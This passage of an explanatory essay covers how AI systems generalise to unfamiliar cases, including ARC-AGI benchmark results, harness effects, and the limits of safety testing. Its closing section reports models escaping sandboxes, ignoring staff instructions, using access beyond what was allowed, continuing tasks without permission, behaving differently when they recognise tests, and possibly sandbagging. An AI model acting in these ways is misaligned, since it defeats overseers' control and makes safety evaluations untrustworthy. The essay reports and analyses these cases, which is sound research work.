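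They announce a proof but call the argument a sketch, and much depends on what counts as "practical". Some setting of the weights gives the right answer about yesterday's news, and a developer could reach it by training the model on today's newspaper. The question is out of reach only until someone supplies the information, so the claim amounts to saying that no system can use information it doesn't have. That is a good answer to anyone who expects larger models to make outside sources unnecessary, but it applies equally to people, since a doctor can't know about a drug recall that nobody has announced. The claim about calculation is less secure, because it relies on failures observed in existing networks and on mathematical results that are only suggestive.

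A system can handle more tasks when it can consult documents, calculators or people that supply something its weights lack. Wang and colleagues call this result "tautological by design". Their more substantial proposal is that a system should diagnose why a case is unfamiliar before choosing a response. A question about yesterday's events calls for a search, a long multiplication calls for a calculator, and an unusual medical image may call for a change to the weights. They call a system "agentic" only if it makes this diagnosis, chooses among several responses, can use outside resources, and checks the result and tries again if necessary. A chatbot that searches before every answer is not agentic by this definition, because it does not choose its response to fit the case.

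The paper discusses seven objections and concedes two, one of them only in part. It partly concedes that outside resources bring new failures: a search can return the wrong document, a tool can give a wrong result, and errors can build up over many steps. Its reply is that someone can inspect a document or a tool's output, while a model's invented answer offers nothing to inspect. This is an advantage only if someone checks them. The paper fully concedes that its earlier claim was wrong, and that the agentic approach cannot do everything that changes to the model can. For example, no action during use can replace a good choice of training data.

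A system that looks up a subject it knows nothing about still depends on its weights, because its training must have prepared it to write a sensible query, read the results and notice when one is implausible.

### Causal models

If a system has learned what causes what, most of its knowledge stays valid after some changes. Suppose flu causes a fever in 80% of people who have it, and 5% of everyone else has a fever for other reasons. The share of people with flu is 1% in summer and 10% in winter, but these fever rates stay the same.

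| | Summer | Winter |
|---|---|---|
| People with flu | 1% | 10% |
| Fever among people with flu | 80% | 80% |
| Fever among people without flu | 5% | 5% |
| People with a fever | 5.8% | 12.5% |
| Flu among people with a fever | 14% | 64% |
| Flu among people without a fever | 0.2% | 2.3% |

The first three rows and the last three describe the same people equally well. When winter comes, someone who stored the first three has to update only one number, while someone who stored the last three has to update all of them.

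Schölkopf writes this idea as a product. For variables X₁ to Xₙ, with the direct causes of each as its "parents":

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

Each factor describes one mechanism. An intervention changes some factors and leaves the others unchanged. A drug that lowers fever, for instance, changes how often people have a fever but not how many have flu. A new strain of flu might also cause fever less often, but a change to one mechanism needn't invalidate what the system has learned about the others.

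Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that a system that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. In their setting, an agent observes some facts, makes one decision and receives a payoff. An intervention then changes the environment by fixing a variable at some value, shifting it or reversing it, or by making one of several such changes at random with known probabilities. The agent is told what the intervention was but can't practise under the new conditions. Its regret is the gap between its expected payoff and the best possible expected payoff. If its regret is small under all such interventions, its decisions alone are enough to reconstruct an approximate causal model of everything that affects the payoff. The reconstruction is exact if the regret is zero.

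The proof looks for the points where the agent changes its decision. For example, an agent might win one unit for correctly guessing whether a patient has a fever. It is told that with probability r the patient has taken a drug that always prevents fever, and that otherwise someone has infected the patient with flu. If flu causes fever in 80% of cases, the chance of fever is (1 − r) × 0.8. As r increases, an agent with no regret will stop guessing "fever" at r = 0.375, where this chance falls to one half. An observer who doesn't know the 80% rate can calculate it from that switching point, as 0.5/0.625. A similar series of guesses about patients kept free of flu gives a rate of 5%, and the difference shows that flu causes fever. If the agent's regret can be as high as 0.05, it may switch too early or too late, so the estimate for flu could be anywhere from 76% to 84%.

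Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make good decisions under such interventions. Their results have several conditions:

- The agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment, including those it can't observe.
- Its decision must not affect the environment. This excludes most of robotics and all performative prediction, though Richens and Everitt expect that the proof can be extended.
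- The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves.
- The main theorem can fail in a few finely balanced environments.

No person is robust to every intervention, so the theorem does not show that general intelligence requires a complete causal model. Richens and Everitt expect an agent robust to fewer changes to have learned correspondingly less. They claim that such an agent's decisions carry the same information as a causal diagram, but not that the agent contains anything like one.

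The theorem doesn't require the agent to keep learning. A model with fixed weights could in principle handle all these changes, if its input described them and it had already learned the causes. But passively collected data is often not enough to learn causes from. In Schölkopf's example, European countries with more storks have more births. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or economic development might affect both. Without further assumptions, a learner can't determine which explanation is right using only the figures for storks and births. It needs another kind of data, such as the results of experiments.

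There is some evidence that a network trained only on prediction can learn to model the process that produced its data. Richens and Everitt cite a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, in which researchers found a representation of the board. When the researchers altered this representation, the predicted moves changed to match, even for positions outside the training distribution.

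### Learning after deployment

A system that adapts to a task and then discards what it learned never accumulates experience. The obvious remedy is **continual learning**, which means continuing to train the system on the cases it encounters. But new training can damage what the system learned before.

Suppose a program estimates how much extras add to the price of a used car. In its first batch of data, every car has both leather seats and a sunroof, which together add €2,000. Starting from zero, the usual training procedure assigns €1,000 to each. In the second batch, the cars have leather seats but no sunroof, and the leather adds €1,500. Training on this batch raises the figure for leather to €1,500 and leaves the sunroof at €1,000, so the program now overvalues the pair at €2,500. Values of €1,500 for leather and €500 for the sunroof would fit both batches, but training on the second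 batch alone does not lead to them.

This is **catastrophic forgetting**, which the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described in neural networks in 1989. Mixing some of the old cars into the second batch prevents it here. Wang and colleagues mention such interference, cost and delay as reasons to retrieve new facts instead of training them into the weights.

Old examples mislead a learner once the rule behind them changes, so the learner has to decide how long to rely on them. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is near 50% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with every toss. An average over the last ten tosses is nearly up to date, but it is typically off by 16 points because of luck. An average over the last 300 tosses is much less affected by luck, but it lags 15 points behind. The typical error is smallest, at 7 points, when the average covers about 80 tosses. If the coin changes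 ten times as fast, the best number is 17 tosses and the error is 15 points. A learner that also estimated the trend could do better, but only if the trend lasted.

Long training can also reduce a network's ability to learn anything new, a problem called **loss of plasticity**. In 2023, Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported training a network to distinguish pairs of ImageNet categories, one pair after another. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early pair to 77% on the two-thousandth, about the same as a simple linear model. They largely prevented the decline by continually resetting a few of the network's least useful units to random values.

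These remedies are partial, and in late 2026 developers still usually avoid the problem by freezing the weights between releases and keeping new information in documents or notes that the model can reread. A note can preserve a fact immediately, but the model can use it only in ways that its existing weights allow. For example, no input made the network trained on ordinary coins the best forecaster for the bag of two, but new weights did.

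Each method replaces the i.i.d. assumption with a different requirement:

| Method | What may now change | What must not change |
|---|---|---|
| Broader training data | The mix of cases, within the range covered | The right answer to a given input |
| In-context learning | The task | The source that tasks come from |
| Test-time adaptation | The rule, from one task to the next | The rule within a task |
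| Reasoning and search | The problem as a whole | The steps that solve it, and what counts as a correct result |
| Retrieval and tools | The facts and calculations needed | The reliability of the sources and tools |
| Causal models | Some of the mechanisms, if the system can tell which | The other mechanisms |
| Continual learning | The rule, over time | Each rule, for as long as it takes to learn it |

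## What the tests on unfamiliar tasks show

In his 2024 interview with Patel, Chollet said he would change his mind about language models if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapts on the spot to a task that is new relative to its training data. He did not say how many cases that would take, but he made two predictions specific enough to check.

### Two predictions from 2024

Patel asked about a language model reaching 80% on ARC within a year. Chollet said he was "pretty skeptical".

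The rules behind ARC's coloured grids are simple. In one puzzle on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog, the rule is to draw a line between single blue squares and turn a rectangle blue if the line crosses it. In others, objects fall as if pulled by gravity, or everything disappears except the largest shape. Chollet told Patel that average people score about 85%.

Six months later, in December 2024, Chollet announced that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering, had passed 80%. It scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. At the cheaper setting, each public puzzle cost about $17. Willison estimated that running all 400 public puzzles at the more expensive setting would have cost over $1.1 million. Chollet called the result a surprising and important jump, and said o3 had an ability to adapt to new tasks that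 earlier GPT models had never shown.

Chollet's forecast was therefore wrong, but he had told Patel that he would discount a score from a model trained to anticipate the test, and OpenAI had trained o3 on ARC's public training puzzles. He mentioned this training in his announcement but still called the score a breakthrough. His forecast was also about models that retrieve stored patterns, whereas he guessed that o3 searches through many possible chains of reasoning. Willison wondered whether such a system was still a language model. If it isn't, then hardly any leading model of 2026 is one either, and Chollet's forecast was about a kind of system that developers have largely moved on from.

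Chollet's other prediction was that a Bay Area self-driving car would fail in London, or even in New York, without training there.

Robotaxi launches can't settle this, because companies prepare their cars for a city first. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in San Francisco, started testing in New York in 2025 with a specialist behind the wheel, and announced similar preparations for London. If the cars do well there, Chollet can reply that they had learned the city. Wayve, a London company, has come closer to a real trial. It reported in 2025 that a system trained on British roads needed about 500 hours of American driving data, or roughly three months of full-time driving, to drive as well in the United States as at home. On the company's figures, Chollet was right that the car needs local data, but most of what it had learned in Britain seems to have carried over, even though Americans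 drive on the other side of the road.

### The record on ARC

ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, has twice replaced its test as scores rose. ARC-AGI-2 kept the coloured grids but made the rules harder. Chollet expected o3 to score below 30% on it and a smart person to still score over 95%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. Players must learn by trial and error what each control does and what counts as winning. People solved all 135 games without preparation, but no leading model reached 1% at launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The December 2026 results come from a news report, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

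| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| | 2024 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| | December 2024 | o3 | 75.7%, or 87.5% with more computation |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Contest winner | 24.03% |
| | December 2026 | Contest winner | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| | July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up |
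| | December 2026 | Contest winner | 72.56% |
| | December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100%, in the more favourable set-up |

The contest winners can run offline, without calling a company's model over the internet, so their rows are not directly comparable with the others.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 also mean something different from scores on the earlier tests. For each level of a game, the score is:

(human's actions / model's actions)², but never more than 1

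If the human needed 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 50 gets 4%. A total of 62.7% could come from a model that finishes every level with about 26% more actions than the human, or from one that matches the human on some levels and never finishes others. At the launch, the formula compared models with the second-best of ten first-time players, which is a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game records that the average human tester would score 48%.

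### Why GPT-6 Astra has two scores

A harness is the program that connects a model to a game. It gives the model the state of the game, sends the model's moves to the game, and controls how much of the model's earlier work remains available to it.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one move to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it condenses the earlier part.

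OpenAI had complained about the usual harness in July. After every move, that harness threw away the model's private reasoning and left only a record of moves with brief notes. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the oldest messages went too. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output. This was a company testing its own model, but ARC Prize found an even larger difference for Astra:

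| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly matters. In the Standard harness, low reasoning effort did worse than no reasoning. ARC Prize doesn't explain this, but a model that reasons privately may write less in its notes and then lose the reasoning.

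TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which many reports compare, come from different harnesses. With the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two models released in the same year.

The Standard harness is the fairer test for comparing companies, and ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to pass under those conditions. But Chollet's first step is about whether a trained system can cope with an unfamiliar task, and the adapter's score seems more relevant to that question. Human players can remember their reasoning between moves, and the adapter lets the system do the same without giving it any knowledge of the games.

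A harness can also contain the solution. In a test with Duke University, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a harness that people had built by hand for that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The first score mostly reflected the skill of the people who built the harness.

### Adaptation or practice

Chollet warned Patel that "with enough scale, you can always cheat" on ARC. He said someone could make hundreds of thousands of puzzles by hand, use a computer to multiply them into hundreds of millions, and get a high score because some of them would resemble the hidden ones.

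Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, tiny by current standards, trained only on ARC data. After about four hours on one processor, it solved 76% of the public test puzzles. That is close to the result of o3's cheaper run, though on a different set of puzzles. The network can only do ARC puzzles, so a high score on ARC-AGI-1 is poor evidence of general intelligence. On ARC-AGI-2, it solved only about 17%.

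Astra's play looks more like adaptation. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. Once a leading model has figured out how a game works, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person, although ARC Prize had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

Astra's notes show part of how it does this. It invented a shorthand for each game to record where things were, what each control did and which moves should come next. In a separate set-up that let it write and run programs, it built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a program for finding its way, then added one for combat and another for predicting the guards' patrols. It also wrote a program to check its predictions against what happened, which it wouldn't have needed if it were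 using a stored solution to some other maze.

None of this rules out practice on similar games. The format had been public since March, with 25 games that anyone could play. A model that has practised on many small games may have learned a good general way to explore them, just as the network trained to forecast coins learned its method. Chollet could fairly ask how far beyond small games Astra's method works. ARC Prize says that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, and lack the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

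A model's score on the day a new kind of test appears is better evidence, because its developer has had no chance to prepare. The models of early 2026 passed the older tests easily, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, but the best of them scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 when it appeared. The harness can explain only part of this. Better memory tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score, but the same improvement would have raised 0.37% to only about 1%. Astra has no comparable first-day result, because its developers had known the format for months.

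Games released after a model's training offer another test. OpenAI cites a demonstration by the researcher Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, which was released after the model's knowledge cutoff. This is only one success, and much of the game would have been familiar because it is a sequel to a well-known one.

Chollet's view has changed with the results, though less than the scores have. In January 2025 he wrote that passing ARC-AGI-1 shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", meaning more than the recall of memorised skills, but reveals little about how close a system is to a human. Later that year, Chollet (2025) wrote in *Benchmarking Agentic Intelligence* that large-scale pre-training had plateaued on true generalization. After the release of ARC-AGI-3, he told the magazine Fast Company that any rapid improvement in its scores would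 represent real progress towards AGI. The scores then rose rapidly. He was one of the reviewers of ARC Prize's analysis of Astra, which describes the model as meaningful progress towards generalization but does not claim it is AGI.

This is compatible with his 2024 conclusion, which was about models that stop learning and only get bigger. It is much harder to reconcile with the first step of his argument, because Astra learns games that were hidden from its developers even though its weights stay fixed while it plays.

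### When the training data are known

Nobody outside OpenAI can check what Astra was trained on. Researchers who train their own small networks know exactly which cases are unfamiliar, but they have to use much simpler tasks.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, trained networks to transform short strings of letters step by step. One operation shifted each letter along the alphabet, and another moved the letters to new positions. Applying two operations in a row gives four possible combinations. A network that had learned to do three of them perfectly almost never got the fourth right, even though it had used both operations many times. A small amount of further training on the missing combination fixed this. Networks trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five.

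This fits Chollet's remark to Patel that language models could decode a message whose letters had been shifted by three or five places, which are common choices on the internet, but failed when the shift was nine. A shift of nine is no harder than a shift of five for anyone who understands the method.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, got a different result by varying how diverse the training data were. Their networks saw an example such as "fox hen hen" followed by "cup pen", and had to supply the next word. The example follows the pattern ABB, so the answer is "pen". After "fox hen fox", which follows ABA, it would be "cup". (The real experiments used arbitrary symbols in place of words.)

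In some of the training sets, each word appeared only in the A role or only in the B role, so a network could do well by remembering which words belonged in which role. Li and Webb reversed the roles in the test, keeping the same two patterns but putting every word in a role it had never had in training. The test sequences were out of distribution by construction, because they had a probability of zero in the training data.

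Networks trained this way on two patterns and a vocabulary of 100 words failed the reversed test, but those trained with a much larger vocabulary passed it. Both had scored close to 100% on ordinary test data, so the usual held-out test did not distinguish them. A likely reason is that memorizing every word's role gets harder as the vocabulary grows, while the rule stays equally simple.

Li and Webb also looked for the rule inside the networks. They found the internal activity that marks an example as ABA or ABB and replaced one with the other. If the answer then changes to fit the other pattern, the network must be using a record of the pattern itself. They call the share of trials in which this happens the flip rate:

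| What they varied | Less diverse training | More diverse training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of training examples | 200: near 0% | 100,000: 100% |
| Size of vocabulary | 50 words: 0% | 500 words: close to 100% |
| Number of patterns, with 100 words | 2 patterns: 5% | 10 patterns: 95% |

The researchers took these measurements when the networks first reached 95% accuracy. Networks with small vocabularies often began with a solution that didn't use the rule, then switched to one that did after much longer training. The network's design mattered surprisingly little, as the same signs appeared in a very plain network that lacks the features people usually credit for such abilities.

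Differences in training diversity may explain why the two studies reached different results. Zhao and colleagues used only two operations, so training did little to favor a general way of combining them. In Li and Webb's experiments, networks trained with low diversity also failed on unfamiliar cases. Neither study shows how much diversity a harder task would require. But Li and Webb's result shows that the first step of Chollet's argument is not a general law, because a network with fixed weights was reliable on cases that its training distribution excluded.

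Studies of image-text models show which unfamiliar cases models handle badly in more realistic data. CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions from the web, recognises objects in sketches and paintings much better than older classifiers do. To test whether this was because CLIP had seen near-copies of the test pictures, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues removed the training pictures that most resembled them and trained the model again. It kept most of its advantage. In a later study they removed all artwork and trained the model on photographs alone. It then did much worse on artwork, so CLIP needs to have seen some artwork to do well on it, though not near-copies of the test pictures.

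Scores tend to fall gradually when inputs are mildly unfamiliar. Suresh and colleagues, whose misspelt exam questions lowered GPT-5-thinking-nano's score by about five points, also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller open model. Its score fell from 66.7% to 51.0% when 5% of the words had a typing error. GPT-4o mini lost about seven points at that level, but only six more when 75% of the words had errors. Models that scored higher on clean questions lost less, much like the image classifiers whose accuracies lay along a line.

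### Questions without a known answer

A model can't have memorised the answer to a question that nobody has answered. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks of points and links. The conjecture is that if a network stays connected when any one link is removed, some set of loops together passes over every link exactly twice.

This is strong evidence against the view that models only repeat what they have read, but weaker evidence about adaptation. Chollet had already granted that interpolation can be creative, and a new proof may combine known methods in a new way. Companies also tend to announce the problems their models solve, not the ones they fail on. Testing a model on a fixed list of problems with a fixed budget avoids this selection. On FrontierMath Erdős, a collection of open problems, such a run solved 2 out of 68.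 That is a low rate, though solving even one would be an achievement for most mathematicians.

Mathematics also has the advantage that proofs can be checked, whereas in much research somebody has to judge whether a result answers the question. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, which a program can check, by themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and authors may be especially strict about their own subject, but both times the agents failed on the part of the work that needed judgement.

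Forecasting tests a model on events that have not happened yet. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asks people and models for the probability of such events. It grades them with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who says 80% about an event that happens scores 0.04, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025 the institute reported an average of 0.081 for superforecasters, people with an excellent forecasting record, and 0.101 for the best language model. It estimated that models would match superforecasters around the end of 2026 if the trend continued.

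Systems built around language models have also entered the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. One from the British company Mantic came eighth in the summer of 2025, ahead of hundreds of people.

Good forecasts of unseen events don't prove that a model can handle a changed rule. Many questions ask whether a price will pass some level or whether an official will still be in office next month. Most of these are new cases under familiar rules, so the past is a good guide to them. To test how well models handle changed rules, one would have to score the questions where the usual pattern broke separately and compare models with people on those. People also do badly on such questions, so either could score higher.

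### Where the main critics and defenders stand

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. Astra's result fits this claim least well, because it learned unfamiliar games with fewer actions than the typical human. He could answer that ARC Prize counts only the actions within a game. That count excludes Astra's earlier training, which certainly covered far more than any person could read or play in a lifetime.

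*AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling*, a November 2025 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares how quickly humans and AI learn the strategy game StarCraft II. DeepMind's program AlphaStar played the equivalent of 60,000 years against itself to reach the top league. On the essay's very generous assumption that a professional player needs 23 years of practice, the human learns more than 2,500 times faster. The essay adds that the best players may have learned to beat AlphaStar by playing it repeatedly, while AlphaStar did not learn from them.

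The comparison is fair for AlphaStar, which learned one game from an enormous amount of play. It is less fair for a model that learns a new game in one session, because that model's training also supports everything else it can do. The essay also asked why language models had not produced a single correct and new idea in any scientific or academic field. The proof of the cycle double cover conjecture would be such an idea, if it holds up. The essay's point about learning from opponents still applies, because a model with fixed weights keeps nothing from one match to the next unless the experience is stored outside the weights.

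Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a similar point in an interview with Patel in September 2025. He argued that language models are a dead end because they learn to imitate what people say, have no real goals and do not learn from what happens to them. ARC-AGI-3 is directly relevant because players are not told the rules or aims of its games and can discover them only by acting. Astra discovered both, but it learned them by keeping notes and reasoning in its input, and its weights did not change. The disagreement is almost entirely about whether that counts as learning from experience.

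The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that AI needs explicit symbols and models of the world. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive and its shorthand for the games "extraordinarily vindicating". He says the key question is how robust this ability is, and he expects plenty of failures on open-ended real-world tasks. Li and Webb's experiments support him in part, since their networks generalised well when they had learned something like symbols. But the experiments also count against the view that engineers must build symbols in, because even a very plain network learned something like them from diverse data.

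OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at Astra's launch that people may one day date the creation of AGI to about this time, and perhaps to this model. In Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, independent researchers object that Astra's record scores owe more to heavily optimised prompts than to general intelligence. That objection does not fit the 62.7% very well, since the Standard harness gives no company's model special treatment. But the 62.7% is also the hardest figure to reconcile with Brockman's suggestion, because it shows how much Astra's performance still depends on the program around it.

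Patel, who had argued for scaling in 2024, became more doubtful. In June 2025 he wrote that AGI was not imminent because models' inability to keep learning on the job was a huge bottleneck.

In the interview a year earlier, he had told Chollet that many believers in scale agreed that a model must adapt while it works, but thought this ability would be fairly simple to add to a large enough model. Chollet replied that it was not just a technical detail and said, "It is everything." Later results partly support both sides. Models that developers had enlarged for years scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, which is hard to explain if performance depends mostly on scale. Yet the system that passed it six months later came from one of the companies most committed to scale. To separate the contribution of scale from that of reasoning training and memory, researchers would have to give a much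 smaller model the same training and memory as Astra and compare the scores.

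## What a safety test says about later behaviour

A model's abilities can carry over to new conditions, as GPT-6 Astra's did to unfamiliar games, but its developers still depend on the i.i.d. assumption when they test whether it is safe. A safety test samples the model's behaviour, and it supports a claim about later use only if that use resembles the test.

### Ten thousand trials without a failure

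Suppose a company gives a model 10,000 tasks and the model does nothing harmful in any of them. In the best case, the tasks are independent draws from the distribution that the model will meet in use. If it fails each task with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^10,000. With 95% confidence, the company can rule out any p that makes this chance smaller than 5%. The limit is where

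(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05

which gives p = 0.0003, or 3 in 10,000. For n trials without a failure, the limit is about 3/n. This is more than 40 times tighter than Hoeffding's margin for the same number of trials.

A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would still mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The true rate may be far lower, but the company would need about 3 billion trials without a failure to show that it is below one in a billion.

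The limit also applies only to the unit the company tested. If each trial was a single action and a real job takes 1,000 actions, the same limit allows a failure in up to 30% of jobs.

Now suppose 1% of later uses are of a kind missing from the test. The model might fail on every one of them, which would add 10 million failures per billion uses. More trials of the kinds already tested would not reduce that number.

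### When the aim does not carry over

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the program still dodged the enemies and ran to the end of the level, generally ignoring the coin.

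In **goal misgeneralisation**, a system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one that training rewarded. A formal definition requires that the system earns little reward in the new conditions, and that its actions are more probable for a system pursuing some goal than for one with no goal. A program that got stuck would not meet the second requirement.

"Run to the right" is a shortcut, like recognising cows by the grass. The usual held-out test would not reveal it, because every new level generated in the same way also has its coin at the end. A program that ran right could pass 10,000 such levels. Langosco and colleagues argue that a wrong aim might be more dangerous than a lack of ability, because the system can use all its skill to pursue it.

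When just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins, the program went for the coin much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and finds that coins scattered over the last fifth of each training level were enough for the program to find coins anywhere. But the variety has to be of the right kind, since the original levels already varied a great deal in everything except the coin's position.

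In another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments, a program learned to reach a yellow line in a maze. Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time. This is a mistake only if the developer cared about shape rather than colour, and the training data was consistent with either goal.

Clear cases are harder to find in current models, though several incidents look similar. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff told it to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, a workplace chat service, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and posted the results on GitHub, whereas earlier models had given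 up.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it continued tasks without asking permission.

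In these cases, as in CoinRun, the models were capable but did something their developers did not want. But Langosco and colleagues knew what their program had been rewarded for, whereas outsiders do not know what Claude or Astra were rewarded for. Training may have accidentally rewarded rule-breaking, in which case the models were doing what they had been trained to do. Some failures may also come from a lack of ability. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well during long tasks, and that training them to remember better also improved their behaviour. The incidents are only suggestive evidence of goal misgeneralisation, but they show that tests made up of short tasks can miss serious problems.

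### Models that recognise tests

Developers can change the details of a test, such as where a coin is placed in a game, but the model is still being tested. A model that can tell tests from real use may behave differently in each, even when the tasks are otherwise identical. Researchers call the ability to recognise a test **evaluation awareness**.

In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, and OpenAI reported that it had risen from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. Anthropic has since published figures on a different measure. An investigator examines a model's internal activity in each test transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of the test appears to have shaped a specific choice. On the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, gives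 the share of transcripts that scored at least 6:

| Model | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The measures differ, so these figures do not continue the rise from 2% to 20.6%. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers a common way to measure both how well models recognise tests and how recognisable each test is. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to assess one model's alignment (how far it behaves as its developers intend) because the model too often said it was being tested.

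Suppose the model recognised 43% of the 10,000 clean trials as tests, and nobody knows how it would have behaved in those trials if it hadn't. If the remaining 5,700 are still typical of real use, the limit rises from 3 to about 5 failures in 10,000. If the model recognised 99%, only 100 trials remain and the limit is 3%. If it recognised all of them, there is no limit. The calculation requires knowing which trials the model recognised. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts that models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect.

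A model that recognises a test may still behave as it would anywhere else. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models had a "compliance gap" (a difference in how often they complied under different conditions) of more than 1%. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, however, reports that models which reason a lot about the tests themselves respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so a test may rank models correctly even if it gets their failure rates wrong.

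Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox on more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than earlier models that it suspected it was being tested, so part of the improvement might be confined to tests.

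Opus 5.5 went outside the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, about a sixth as often as Mythos 5.1. Recognising that they were being tested probably does not explain most of this difference, because the two models have nearly the same awareness score. The comparison is rough, since the awareness scores come from a different set of tests. As cheema complains, Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of how awareness changed the model's behaviour.

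A model might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi suspects GPT-6.2 Astra of sandbagging because outside evaluators disagreed about its abilities in biology. This is weak evidence, since evaluators using different tests can disagree even when a model isn't sandbagging.

### Better tests, monitoring and staged release

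Developers can make tests more varied and realistic. In one method, OpenAI takes real conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. For tasks that involve tools, another model imitates the tools' responses. The test uses requests from real people, but developers still have to assume that future requests will be similar and that the new model won't notice the imitation. OpenAI warns that newer models may easily recognise a setting as artificial even if it seemed realistic to the previous generation.

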